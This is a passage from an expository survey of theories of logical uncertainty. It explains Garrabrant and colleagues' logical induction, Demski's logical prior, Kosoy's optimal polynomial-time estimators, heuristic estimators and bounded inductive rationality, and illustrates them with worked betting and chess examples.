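A bookmaker who has already done a calculation can beat someone who hasn't. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a weaker standard than coherence. It requires only that no bookmaker with limited computing power can keep winning for ever. They prove that a program can meet this standard and that many other good properties follow from it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents their theory as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

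Logical induction describes beliefs that change over time, because no program can compute a finished set of coherent beliefs about arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) study assignments of probabilities that add up correctly and give every theorem of arithmetic probability 1. They prove that no program can even approach all the probabilities in such an assignment steadily from below, or all of them steadily from above. At best, a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that eventually settles on the right number. Because you can never tell how close the latest guess is, or whether it is too high or too low, Mercier and colleagues judge these probabilities useless to finite beings.

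They don't discuss logical induction, which also produces guesses that settle down in this way. Settling down is easy to achieve. A program could give every sentence probability 0 until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and it would eventually be right about every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted guesses that are reasonable before proofs are found.

### Proofs, prices and traders

Logical induction divides time into days. On each day *n*, a theorem-proving program called the deductive process publishes a finite list, *D*<sub>n</sub>, of everything it has proved so far. For example, *D*<sub>n</sub> might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters.

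On day *n*, the reasoner publishes a price P<sub>n</sub>(φ) for a share that pays $1 if the sentence φ is true. A price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75%. The whole sequence of prices is called a market.

A trader is a program that buys and sells shares at these prices. On day *n*, it must compute its order within a number of steps polynomial in *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>, so its computing time can grow each day, but not exponentially. One trader in Garrabrant and colleagues' paper buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each, sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. The order has a net cost of $2.47.

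Orders can depend on the day's prices, but only continuously. A trader may buy more of a share as its price falls, but it can't switch suddenly from selling to buying when the price drops below 50 cents.

### What counts as exploiting the market

A trader may hold shares in sentences that haven't been proved or disproved, so the theory values those shares in every "plausible world". A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day *n* if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in *D*<sub>n</sub> true, where *D*<sub>n</sub> is the set of sentences the deductive process has proved by day *n*. Many plausible worlds are impossible, because they contradict some law of arithmetic that the deductive process hasn't proved yet.

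On each day, then, a trader has a range of plausible net worths, one for each plausible world. It exploits the market if the set of all these net worths,

{ value in *W* of all trades up to day *n* : *n* ≥ 1, *W* plausible on day *n* },

is bounded below but not bounded above. In other words, there is a limit to how much it could ever seem to have lost, but no limit to how much it could seem to have gained. A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

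For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever and the proof is found on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $4.50 by day 9, and in some plausible worlds it has lost all that money. From day 10, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $50 ahead on day 100 and $500 ahead on day 1,000. Its profit keeps growing although it never risked more than $4.50, so it exploits the market.

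A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, a trader can buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, paying $5 in total. Once the proof appears, those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### Selling three moves

Suppose a player has exactly three legal moves, and the market prices them at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 1.2, so a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20, later pay out $1 on whichever move the player makes, and gain 20 cents. If the same mispricing recurs in game after game, the trader's gains grow without limit.

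The trader must also keep its possible losses bounded. Until the deductive process proves that the player makes exactly one of the three moves, he makes all three in some plausible worlds, where the trader owes $3 and has a net loss of $1.80. Suppose the trader sold shares in a new game every day, and the proof for game *n* took until day 2*n*. About half its games would be unsettled at any time. After 1,000 days it would be up $100 on the settled games but could be down $900 on the others, and its possible losses would keep growing.

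The trader can avoid this by trading in one game at a time and waiting for the proof before moving to the next. It then never risks more than $1.80. If the three prices add up to 1.2 in infinitely many games, the trader will always have another game to trade in and will exploit the market.

A real trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, so instead of selling one share of each outcome, it could sell a number of shares equal to the sum's excess over 1, here 0.2. That earns 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 cents a game, which still adds up without limit. The same argument works for any fixed error, above or below 1. So if a program can list the games quickly, the sum of the three prices for game *n* on day *n* must tend to 1, however long the proofs take.

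### Finding prices that no trader can beat

To build a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues start by listing all the efficient traders. A program can do this by pairing every possible trading program with every polynomial time limit and cancelling the orders of any program that exceeds its limit.

Next, they make copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy with a budget of *b* dollars places the same orders as the original, but reduces them whenever they could leave the copy with a net loss of more than *b* dollars in some plausible world.

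They then combine all the copies into one "trading firm", in which the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* has weight 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup>. The most the whole firm can lose is

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> Σ<sub>*b*</sub> 2<sup>−*k*−*b*</sup> × *b* = 2 dollars.

Trader *k* joins on day *k*, so the firm runs only finitely many traders on any day. Joining late changes a trader's net worth by only a fixed amount.

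The last step is to find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. The firm's orders depend on the prices, so this step uses a rule that takes a list of prices and adds to each one the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), stopping at 0 and 1. A fixed point is a list of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, the firm doesn't trade any share priced strictly between 0 and 1. It may still buy shares priced at 1, but they can't pay more than they cost, and it may sell shares priced at 0, but it gets nothing for them. So it can't gain in any world.

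Defensive forecasting uses the same idea for a single price. With many prices, the order for one share can depend on the price of another, so adjusting prices one at a time might never finish. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem solves this by guaranteeing that any continuous rule that turns lists of *m* numbers between 0 and 1 into lists of the same kind leaves at least one list unchanged. Traders' orders have to be continuous for the theorem to apply.

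In the three-move example, suppose one trader buys 1 − *s* shares of each move, where *s* is the sum of the three prices, and sells when this number is negative. A second trader's strategy is based on the player making the first move 60% of the time, so it buys 0.6 − *p* shares of that move, where *p* is the move's price. At prices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the firm sells 0.1 shares of the first move and 0.2 of each of the others, so these prices aren't a fixed point. The firm stops trading only when *s* is 1 and *p* is 0.6. The other two prices can then be any that add up to 0.4, such as 0.25 and 0.15.

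The algorithm finds an approximate fixed point, at which the firm can gain at most 2<sup>−*n*</sup> dollars on day *n*, or $1 over all time. This limit prevents every efficient trader from exploiting the market. For example, if trader 3 never risks more than $5 after joining, its copy with a $5 budget makes all the same trades. That copy has weight 2<sup>−8</sup>, or 1/256, so if trader 3's plausible net worth ever exceeded $768, the copy would bring the firm more than $3. The firm's other losses can't exceed $2, so its total gain would be more than $1, contradicting the limit. Trader 3's gains are therefore bounded, and it doesn't exploit the market.

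### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their other theorems mostly by describing a trader who would get rich if the theorem were false. For example, if the price of a sentence kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy below 0.4 and sell above 0.6 each time. So every price converges to a limit, P<sub>∞</sub>(φ).

These limits are coherent. P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) is 1 if φ is a theorem and 0 if arithmetic refutes it, and if arithmetic proves that φ and ψ aren't both true, P<sub>∞</sub>(φ or ψ) = P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) + P<sub>∞</sub>(ψ). Sentences that arithmetic can neither prove nor refute have limits strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of one fell towards 0, a trader could buy a share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total, but there would always be a plausible world in which every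 share was worth $1.

The theorem that does most to distinguish logical induction from waiting for proofs concerns a sequence of theorems φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … that a program can write down quickly, even if proving them is slow. For any such sequence,

P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) → 1.

For example, a slow program might print 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although arithmetic can't prove that it always does. Running the program on one input proves the claim for that input, but for input *n* this might take until day 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Even so, once *n* is large enough, the price of "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input *n*" is close to 1 by day *n*. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying these shares cheaply and profit when the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof.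 After Hardy had checked enough of them, he could reasonably believe the next one before checking it.

Other sequences mix true and false sentences with no pattern that an efficient trader can find. Let φ<sub>n</sub> be the claim that a certain digit of pi, too remote to compute by day *n*, is a 7. If a tenth of these claims are true, both overall and in any subsequence that traders can pick out in advance, then P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) → 0.1. The probability of each claim later moves to 0 or 1, when the deductive process reaches that digit.

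Reasonable prices can still be poorly calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each block has its own remote digit of pi, and its claims are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. The right price for an unsettled claim is 0.5, but after a true block of a billion claims, nearly all the claims priced at 0.5 so far have been true. A logical inductor is therefore guaranteed to be calibrated in the long run only under certain conditions. It is enough that the frequency of true claims converges, or that an efficient program can work out how earlier claims turned out before the market prices the next.

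The theorems about trust say how today's prices relate to later ones. If *f*(*n*) is some day after *n*, and E<sub>n</sub> is an expected value calculated from day *n*'s prices, then

P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) − E<sub>n</sub>[P<sub>*f*(*n*)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>)] → 0.

The chess player analysing a queen sacrifice met this condition, because his first estimate was the average of the estimates he expected to reach. But he could meet it without trusting his later beliefs. For example, he might give φ a probability of 0.5 and expect to become certain of it only if it is false. A further theorem rules this out. It states, roughly, that the current probability of φ, given that its later price will be above *p*, is at least *p*.

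"Roughly" is needed because some sentences are about the prices themselves. One such sentence states that its own price on day *n* will be below 0.8. Traders would buy if they could see that the price would be below 0.8, and sell if they could see that it would be higher. For large *n*, the price on day *n* is so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on. Anyone who knew the exact price would know whether the sentence was true, so the theorem about trust only allows conditioning on a slightly blurred version of the later price.

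### Sure of the winner but not of the move

These theorems have consequences for board games, though Garrabrant and colleagues don't apply them there. One example is an endless series of games between a champion program and a weak one, in which game *n* lasts *n* moves and every position has three legal moves. The reasoner knows the code of both programs, but the programs run too slowly for anyone to replay game *n* by day *n*. The course of each game is then a logical fact, like a remote digit of pi.

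If the champion wins every game, the sentences "the champion wins game *n*" are a sequence of theorems that a program can write down quickly. The price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* therefore tends to 1. If the champion's first moves follow no pattern that traders can find, and the three options occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the prices of those options tend to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

A logical inductor can be nearly certain who will win a game but unsure of the next move, as Yudkowsky was about playing Kasparov. It predicts the winner from the results of earlier games and the move from their opening moves, without adding up the probabilities of whole games. It could also assign the same probabilities to the first move of a program that always loses, while its probability that the program wins tended to 0.

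### Short constraints and exponentially long ones

"Exactly one of the three first moves happens" is a short constraint. It requires

1 − P(first option) − P(second option) − P(third option) = 0,

and a program can write it down quickly for every game. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to satisfy any sequence of linear constraints like this by day *n*, provided that an efficient program can write them down and the sizes of the coefficients add up to less than some fixed limit. Here they add up to 4. On ever larger chessboards the number of legal moves would grow, so the theorem as stated would cover only the error divided by the number of moves.

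The chance that the champion wins is the sum of the chances of all the games it wins. This is also a linear constraint, but it can have up to 3<sup>*n*</sup> terms, or about 10<sup>19</sup> for a game of 40 moves. As games get longer, no efficient trader can write the constraint out, and its coefficients add up to more than any fixed limit, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

Ordinary chess would not show this difference, because the number of possible games stays constant if the same two-player game is repeated forever. A theorem about what happens eventually would therefore apply to the full sum, even with 10<sup>120</sup> terms, but perhaps only after an extremely long time.

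Splitting the long sum into short steps does not ensure that the forecast matches the sum, because small errors can accumulate across the levels of the game tree. For any history *h*, each step would require the price of "the game begins with *h* and the champion wins" to equal the sum of three prices, one for each way of extending *h* by a move. This equation has only four terms, but the theorem guarantees only that its error tends to 0. In a game of 95 moves, the market could price the champion's victory at 1, while the prices for winning after each of the three first moves added up to 0.99, the nine prices one move later added up to 0.98, and so on. The games the champion wins would then have a total price of only 0.05. For a game of *n* moves, a loss of 0.95/*n* at each level tends to 0 as *n* grows, but the gap between the forecast and the sum stays at 0.95.

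A trader could profit from a small gap by trading huge numbers of shares if the trade were risk-free. But it could do this at only a polynomial number of histories, and correcting the prices there might just push the gap deeper into the tree. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a similar problem with calculating a sentence's probability from its probabilities given every combination of truth values for the earlier sentences. There are exponentially many combinations, so small errors would make the answer useless.

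A short constraint can sometimes replace a long sum. If the champion wins every game that it opens with the first option, then "the first option implies a win" covers up to 3<sup>*n*−1</sup> games by constraining two prices. The market comes to price a win at least as high as that opening, however long the proof is, provided the constraint is short.

### Using rollouts to profit from the gap

A trader may also be able to profit without a short constraint if the deductive process proves the moves of a game one at a time and leaves time to trade in between. Like the bettor in the two-move game, the trader needs to know the winning chances that the odds imply after each move. It can estimate those chances with rollouts if the market's odds follow a quick rule.

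Suppose the odds give the champion a 0.05 chance of winning, but the market prices its victory at nearly 1. On the first move, the rollouts give these results.

| Champion's first move | Market price | Chance of winning afterwards, from rollouts | Shares the trader buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first option | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| second option | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| third option | 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.015 |

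The trader spends 5 cents. If the champion plays the third option, the trader receives 7.5 cents, which is just enough to repeat the trade on the next move, since the chance of winning is now 0.075. Whatever the players do, the trader's money in dollars equals the champion's current chance of winning according to the rollouts, so the trader ends with $1 if the champion wins and nothing otherwise. It has therefore paid 5 cents for what the market sells for nearly $1. If it also sells a share in the champion's victory at the start, it gains about 95 cents whoever wins.

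Rollouts are inexact, but the errors are manageable. If every estimate in a 40-move game is within 0.001 of the true value, the errors cost the trader at most 2 × 40 × 0.001 dollars, or 8 cents. Longer games require more accurate estimates, but the number of rollouts needed grows only polynomially with the game's length.

A logical inductor therefore can't go on making such forecasts in infinitely many games under these conditions. Since the champion does win, the trader's profit comes from the odds on the moves, and those odds must shift towards the moves that lead to wins until a program that played by them would win about as often as the champion. There may be no quick rule that produces odds that good. If there isn't, the market's odds must eventually stop following any quick rule, and the trader can no longer predict them well enough to run its rollouts.

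The market may compute its prices for far longer than any trader can run, so it could conceivably find odds that fit the forecast. The theorems don't establish whether it does, or what happens if the odds only approximately follow a quick rule. An error of 0.01 in the price of each move might not matter over ten moves but could wipe out the whole profit over a thousand, and the theorems don't give a rate at which such errors shrink.

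### What the theory cannot say about a particular game

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm's properties hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to appear. No program can calculate how long to wait until any given price is within any given distance of its limit. Such a program could be used to compute the limiting probabilities, and Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic.

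The algorithm is also far too slow to use. On day *n* it has to run up to *n* traders and search for prices that satisfy all of them at once. As the days pass, it adds traders with larger and larger time limits, so it eventually needs more time than any single trader.

A logical inductor can have absurd beliefs on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if you change a logical inductor's probabilities on any finite number of days, even by setting them all to 0 on day 23, it is still a logical inductor. On day 17 it might assign probability 0.12 to "φ and ψ" but only 0.01 to ψ alone. The probability of φ given ψ would then be 1,200% if their definition didn't cap it at 100%.

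The logical induction criterion only rules out making certain kinds of mistakes forever. A person plays only a finite number of games, so none of his beliefs about them could violate it. The criterion therefore can't be used to judge whether Yudkowsky's forecasts for Kasparov and RYK are reasonable.

A logical inductor also has no way to direct its computation toward the questions that matter for a decision. A chess player with ten minutes left needs more accurate probabilities for the position on the board, but the algorithm can't prioritize that position.

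It is also unclear whether its probabilities would help him choose a move. To compare two moves, he needs to know how likely he is to win if he makes each one. If the market prices a move at 0 because his own program is certain not to play it, Garrabrant and colleagues' definition sets every conditional probability given that move to 1. They adopted this convention to simplify their proofs, but it means that "I win" and "I lose" both have probability 1 after any move he is sure to reject.

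## What other theories assign probabilities under limited computation?

Before logical induction, several researchers defined coherent probabilities for every sentence at once, then looked for a program whose estimates would approach them over time.

### Priors over complete theories

A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence φ in the language, either φ or its negation. Assigning coherent probabilities to sentences amounts to choosing a probability distribution over complete theories, where the probability of φ is the total probability of the theories that contain it. Complete theories take the place of trajectories in a joint distribution over chess games, but this distribution is far larger.

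Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) assigns probabilities to logical sentences by building theories at random. A program draws sentences one at a time, with short ones more likely, and adds each to the theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there. The program runs forever, and a sentence's probability is the chance that it is eventually added.

Suppose a language has only four sentences: "the sacrifice forces a win for White", "White can force a win", and their negations. The first sentence implies the second. If sentences are drawn uniformly at random, each of the four has a 1/4 chance of being drawn first.

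| First sentence | Probability | What can join it |
|---|---|---|
| The sacrifice forces a win | 1/4 | White can force a win |
| The sacrifice doesn't force a win | 1/4 | White can or can't force a win, with equal chance |
| White can force a win | 1/4 | The sacrifice does or doesn't force one, with equal chance |
| White can't force a win | 1/4 | The sacrifice doesn't force a win |

"The sacrifice forces a win" has probability 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375, and "White can force a win" has probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 0.625. The second is higher, as coherence requires. The same holds in richer languages. If *A* implies *B* and the program has kept *A*, it can never keep the negation of *B*. Nothing can then rule *B* out, so the program will eventually draw and keep it.

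No program can run this process exactly, because none can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. Demski's approximation spends a limited time looking for a contradiction and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. It stops when the theory contains either the sentence of interest or its negation, then starts again with more time for each search. Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so the proportion of runs that end with the sentence in the theory approaches the right probability. The blog series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later version, by Demski and two colleagues, that samples computer programs instead of sentences.

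At any given time, the approximation may not be coherent. In the four-sentence example, a program that hasn't yet found that the first sentence implies the second gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. One of these is impossible, since the sacrifice can't force a win if White has no forced win. Demski saw some merit in this behaviour because, if a theorem's proof is too long to find in the time available, the program treats the theorem like any unprovable sentence and bases the theorem's probability on how well it fits the evidence.

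However, these priors are bad at using statistical evidence. Suppose you know that a champion program wins exactly 90% of 10<sup>100</sup> numbered games, but nobody can replay them. If you pick a game by a short formula unrelated to the play, you should give the champion a probability of about 0.9 of winning it. Jeremy Hahn listed this in notes that followed a workshop on such priors as one condition a good prior should meet. He explained that Demski's prior fails it, as does another by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and colleagues.

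Demski's prior gives the champion a probability of about 0.5 of winning this game. "The champion wins this game" and its negation are about equally short, so they start with about equal probabilities. One result among 10<sup>100</sup> makes almost no difference to whether the champion wins exactly 90% of the games, so by Bayes' theorem, conditioning on the 90% figure barely changes the probability for this game. The probabilities for all the games must still average 0.9, because they are coherent. The errors are in games with short descriptions, which are the ones people are likely to ask about.

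A weak player's forecast for Kasparov relies on this kind of evidence, so he would do badly with such a prior. He would also have to give Kasparov and RYK the same chance of beating him, since the finished prior is coherent.

Demski's prior has a similar weakness with general laws, because its probability for a law needn't approach 1 however many instances are observed. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) wanted a prior that could confirm general laws. Their other criteria included agreement with ordinary deduction when all the probabilities are 0 or 1.

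In a 2014 report for MIRI, Paul Christiano suggested an algorithm that is fast enough to use and relaxes logical consistency to suit bounded reasoners. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein surveyed the problem for MIRI the following year and concluded that no satisfactory theory yet existed. In a later summary of a year's work, MIRI said its researchers could make probabilities respect logical relations or match observed frequencies, but found it hard to do both, which logical induction does in the limit.

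### Estimators that no efficient program can beat

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet. A car passes with the number plate 7614829, and a friend offers you odds of 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. Roughly one in 16 numbers of about this size is prime. This one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies its chance of being prime by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, giving about 24%. (Kosoy rounds an earlier step and gets 22%.) With a $1 stake, you would gain 0.24 × $10 − 0.76 × $1 = $1.64 on average, so you should take the bet, even though you would lose because the number is 271 × 28,099.

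A single number is either prime or not, so it has no frequency of being prime. Kosoy therefore treats it as a random draw from a distribution of similar questions, such as all number plates. Let *f*(*x*) be the true answer to question *x*, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let *k* measure the size of the questions. A program P that runs in time polynomial in *k* is an optimal estimator if, for every other such program Q,

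E[(P(*x*) − *f*(*x*))<sup>2</sup>] ≤ E[(Q(*x*) − *f*(*x*))<sup>2</sup>] + ε(*k*).

The averages are over questions of size *k*, and the error ε(*k*) shrinks faster than 1/*k*<sup>*d*</sup> for any fixed *d*. Kosoy also considers other bounds on the error.

Suppose you have to estimate the probability that a seven-digit number is prime, knowing that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Always answering 0.24 gives an average squared error of 0.24 × 0.76, or about 0.182, while always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. If you first divide by 7, then answer 0 for the one in seven of these numbers that are divisible by 7 and 0.28 for the rest, the error falls to about 0.173. Computers can test for primes in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator would answer almost exactly 0 or 1.

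Minimising squared error leads to something like a conditional expectation. If someone draws a number and tells you only its last digit, the estimate of *f* with the lowest average squared error is the average of *f* over all numbers with that last digit. Kosoy uses the same measure of error but compares functions that an efficient program can compute from the whole number, instead of functions of the last digit.

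For some questions, the best probability an efficient program can give is always 1/2. Suppose someone picks a hidden string of bits, *x*, and a random string of the same length, *y*, then reveals *y* and the result of applying a one-way permutation to *x*. The question is whether the number of places where *x* and *y* both have a 1 is odd. The revealed strings determine the answer, so a logically omniscient reasoner would assign "odd" a probability of 0 or 1. But no efficient program can do noticeably better than answering 1/2 every time.

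### How far the estimates behave like probabilities

An optimal estimator's errors have almost no correlation with anything an efficient program can compute. Suppose P is the estimate, *f* is the true value, and an efficient program outputs *S*(*x*), which is always 1 or −1. If the average of (P − *f*) × *S* is 0.1, subtracting 0.1 × *S* from P would lower the average squared error by 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.01, so P isn't optimal.

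This leads to calibration. Among the questions to which the estimator gives between 0.7 and 0.8, the proportion with the answer yes must lie in or very near that range, as long as the group isn't too small a share of all questions. Kosoy proves versions of other familiar rules:

- If two events exclude each other, adding their optimal estimates gives an optimal estimate for "one or the other".
- If *M* isn't too rare, dividing the estimate for "*L* and *M*" by the estimate for *M* gives an optimal estimate for *L* on questions where *M* is true.
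- Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average.

If *M* is false but this is hard enough to detect, the probability of *L* given *M* is still well defined, up to a small average difference. This avoids the problem with the remote digit of pi, where assuming the wrong parity implied that the bettor would win a billion dollars.

We can now make the left/right example purely logical. Suppose the rules determine whether going right is brilliant, but no efficient program can predict this better than by using its 10% base rate. If the chances of winning after each move are equally hard to improve on, the optimal estimates are 0.1 for the expert going right, 0.54 for the expert winning and 0.468 for RYK winning. All three are calibrated, so a reasoner can predict the same moves for both players and still expect the expert to do better.

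None of this requires an estimate for every whole game. The rule for adding estimates covers only a few terms at a time, and the guarantee holds only on average over a chosen distribution of questions. If the questions come from Kasparov's games, the estimates may be very poor in positions he would never reach, and rollouts can soon lead to such positions.

### When optimal estimators exist

Kosoy proves that every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator, under a looser standard for small errors, if the program receives a short hint for each problem size. The proof is simple because the hint can be the best short program for that size. Finding the hint may take an enormous amount of computation, or it may be uncomputable.

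For some problems the estimator needs no hint, because a program can efficiently make up questions together with their answers, or with estimates that are right on average. For example, it could multiply primes of its own choosing, as the bookmaker with the two secret primes did. The estimator makes up many such questions, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and picks the one with the lowest squared error. It then runs that program on the real question. This resembles ordinary machine learning, except that it searches through all short programs and is therefore very slow.

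Other problems have no optimal estimator without hints. Suppose all questions of size *k* have the same answer, but no efficient program can find it. For each *k*, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" makes no errors. An optimal estimator would have to do about as well as both, so it would have to find the answers, which no efficient program can do.

### Independence until an argument shows otherwise

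Mathematicians often estimate quantities they can't calculate by treating separate facts as independent. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose as a general rule that an estimator treat quantities as independent until an argument shows they are connected. Their heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity *Y* and a list of arguments π, and return a number, G(*Y* | π).

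For example, if three computations each output 1 on half of their inputs, the initial estimate for all three outputting 1 on the same input is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. An argument then shows that the third computation is the exclusive-or of the first two, which outputs 1 exactly when their outputs differ. The estimate falls to 0 because the third computation outputs 0 whenever the first two both output 1.

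| Number of computations that output 1 | Estimate before the argument | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| one | 3/8 | 0 |
| two | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| three | 1/8 | 0 |

The new estimates still treat the first two computations as independent, because no argument has connected them. Any other pair is independent too. Comparing the outputs two at a time would miss the connection, which someone reading the code could find at once. Christiano and colleagues distinguish this kind of reasoning from running experiments or simulations.

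New arguments can move an estimate in either direction. About one number in 13.8 near a million is prime, so if *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, they would both be prime about 0.52% of the time. But *n* and *n* + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 0.79%, because the chance that neither number is divisible by 3 is 1/3, not the 4/9 that independence would give. Allowing for larger divisors brings it down to about 0.69%.

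Such reasoning has a long history in number theory. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), cites a heuristic argument for Fermat's last theorem that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave in 1971, decades before anyone proved the theorem.

The same rule gives a single value in the earlier example of forty moves that are each probably sound, where de Finetti's theory allowed a wide range. Given no further arguments, a heuristic estimator would treat the moves as independent and estimate the probability that all forty are sound at about 0.13.

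The estimator would also start by treating the expert in the left/right example like RYK. If the expert's move is independent of whether going right is brilliant, the expert wins with probability 0.468. The estimator then receives an argument that the expert checks whether going right is brilliant before moving, and goes right only when it is. This argument connects the move to its quality, so the estimate rises to 0.54. There is no such argument for RYK, so the estimate for RYK stays at 0.468. The estimator can distinguish the two without listing any games.

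### Errors that the estimator can't predict

If an estimator can detect that one of its estimates is probably too low, it should already have raised that estimate. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores ways to make this principle precise. One is iterated estimation, which requires the estimator's current estimate to equal its estimate of what it would output given a longer list of arguments.

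Suppose the estimator is given that the third computation is either the exclusive-or of the first two or its opposite, which outputs 1 when their outputs agree, with no reason to favour either. Its estimate for three 1s will be 0 if it is then given that the computation is the exclusive-or, and 1/4 if it is given the opposite. Its current estimate should be the average of these, 1/8.

A second condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's errors be uncorrelated with its estimates by the estimator's own calculation. This condition can apply even when there is only one question, whereas Kosoy's estimators satisfy a similar condition on actual averages over a distribution of questions.

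Nobody has found a heuristic estimator that does everything Christiano and colleagues want. Their main open problem is to design one that accepts the arguments mathematicians find convincing but not spurious ones. This is difficult because an argument may be correct but misleadingly incomplete. In the prime-number example, someone who presented only the argument about odd and even numbers would double the estimate and leave it too high. Christiano and colleagues describe one simple way to formalise the presumption of independence and explain why it is inadequate.

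They also want the estimator to satisfy coherence conditions. Neyman studied two of these for circuits made of simple logical parts: linearity, which makes the estimate of a sum equal the sum of the estimates, and respect for proofs, which means that a proof about a quantity constrains its estimate. But linearity doesn't make it practical to add up 10<sup>120</sup> estimates. A reasoner who met these conditions could still have estimates for moves and results without calculating any for whole games.

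The approach depends on the hope that surprising mathematical facts have explanations. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* calls this the no-coincidence principle, under which some heuristic argument always adequately explains a quantity to the estimator. If a fact had no such explanation, the estimator might never change its default answer.

### Choosing without probabilities for every proposition

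A bounded agent could also lack probabilities for most propositions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that under many theories of bounded rationality, agents should use probabilities for the results of unfinished calculations, even though we can't expect estimates made with limited computation to obey the laws of probability.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set requirements only for an agent's choices and the rewards it expects from them. In each round *t*, the agent sees a list of options, chooses one, and states an estimate *e*<sub>t</sub> of its reward, then receives the actual reward *r*<sub>t</sub>, between 0 and 1. It never has to estimate what rewards the other options would have given.

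First, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. For any positive margin, the average of *e*<sub>t</sub> − *r*<sub>t</sub> must eventually stay below it. This requirement alone doesn't constrain the agent's choices, since an agent could choose badly and still meet it by making low estimates.

The second requirement concerns hypotheses. On each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, *h*<sub>t</sub>. If the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate, the hypothesis outpromises the agent. An agent may ignore a hypothesis that does this only finitely many times. If it happens infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis by choosing what it recommends on some set of rounds *M*. The hypothesis's record is

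Σ<sub>*t* in *M*</sub> (*r*<sub>t</sub> − *h*<sub>t</sub>).

The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds on which it does so.

Suppose that in every game a player can take a draw, which scores 0.4, or try a sacrifice, which scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The sacrifice works half the time, in no pattern the player can predict. Two hypotheses always recommend the sacrifice.

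| Promise | Average change in the record per test | Expected record after 1,000 tests | What the player must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.20 | −200 | May keep rejecting the hypothesis, but must keep testing it |
| 0.49 | +0.01 | +10 | Must eventually estimate at least 0.49 |

A player who always took the draw and estimated 0.4 would never test either hypothesis, so he would break the second requirement. Once he has to estimate at least 0.49, he must also average at least 0.49, or he would break the first requirement. The draw is worth only 0.4, so he has to choose the sacrifice in nearly all his games. Promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise his average towards 0.5.

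A player can test a bad idea less and less often. If he tests it in games 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, he will have tested it 1,000 times in a million games. Even if he loses 0.5 on each test, his average loss is only 0.0005 per game.

Oesterheld and colleagues apply the same reasoning to digits of pi. Their agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and a payment equal to a remote binary digit of pi. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to bet on the digit when the fixed payment is below 1/2 and to take the fixed payment when it is above 1/2.

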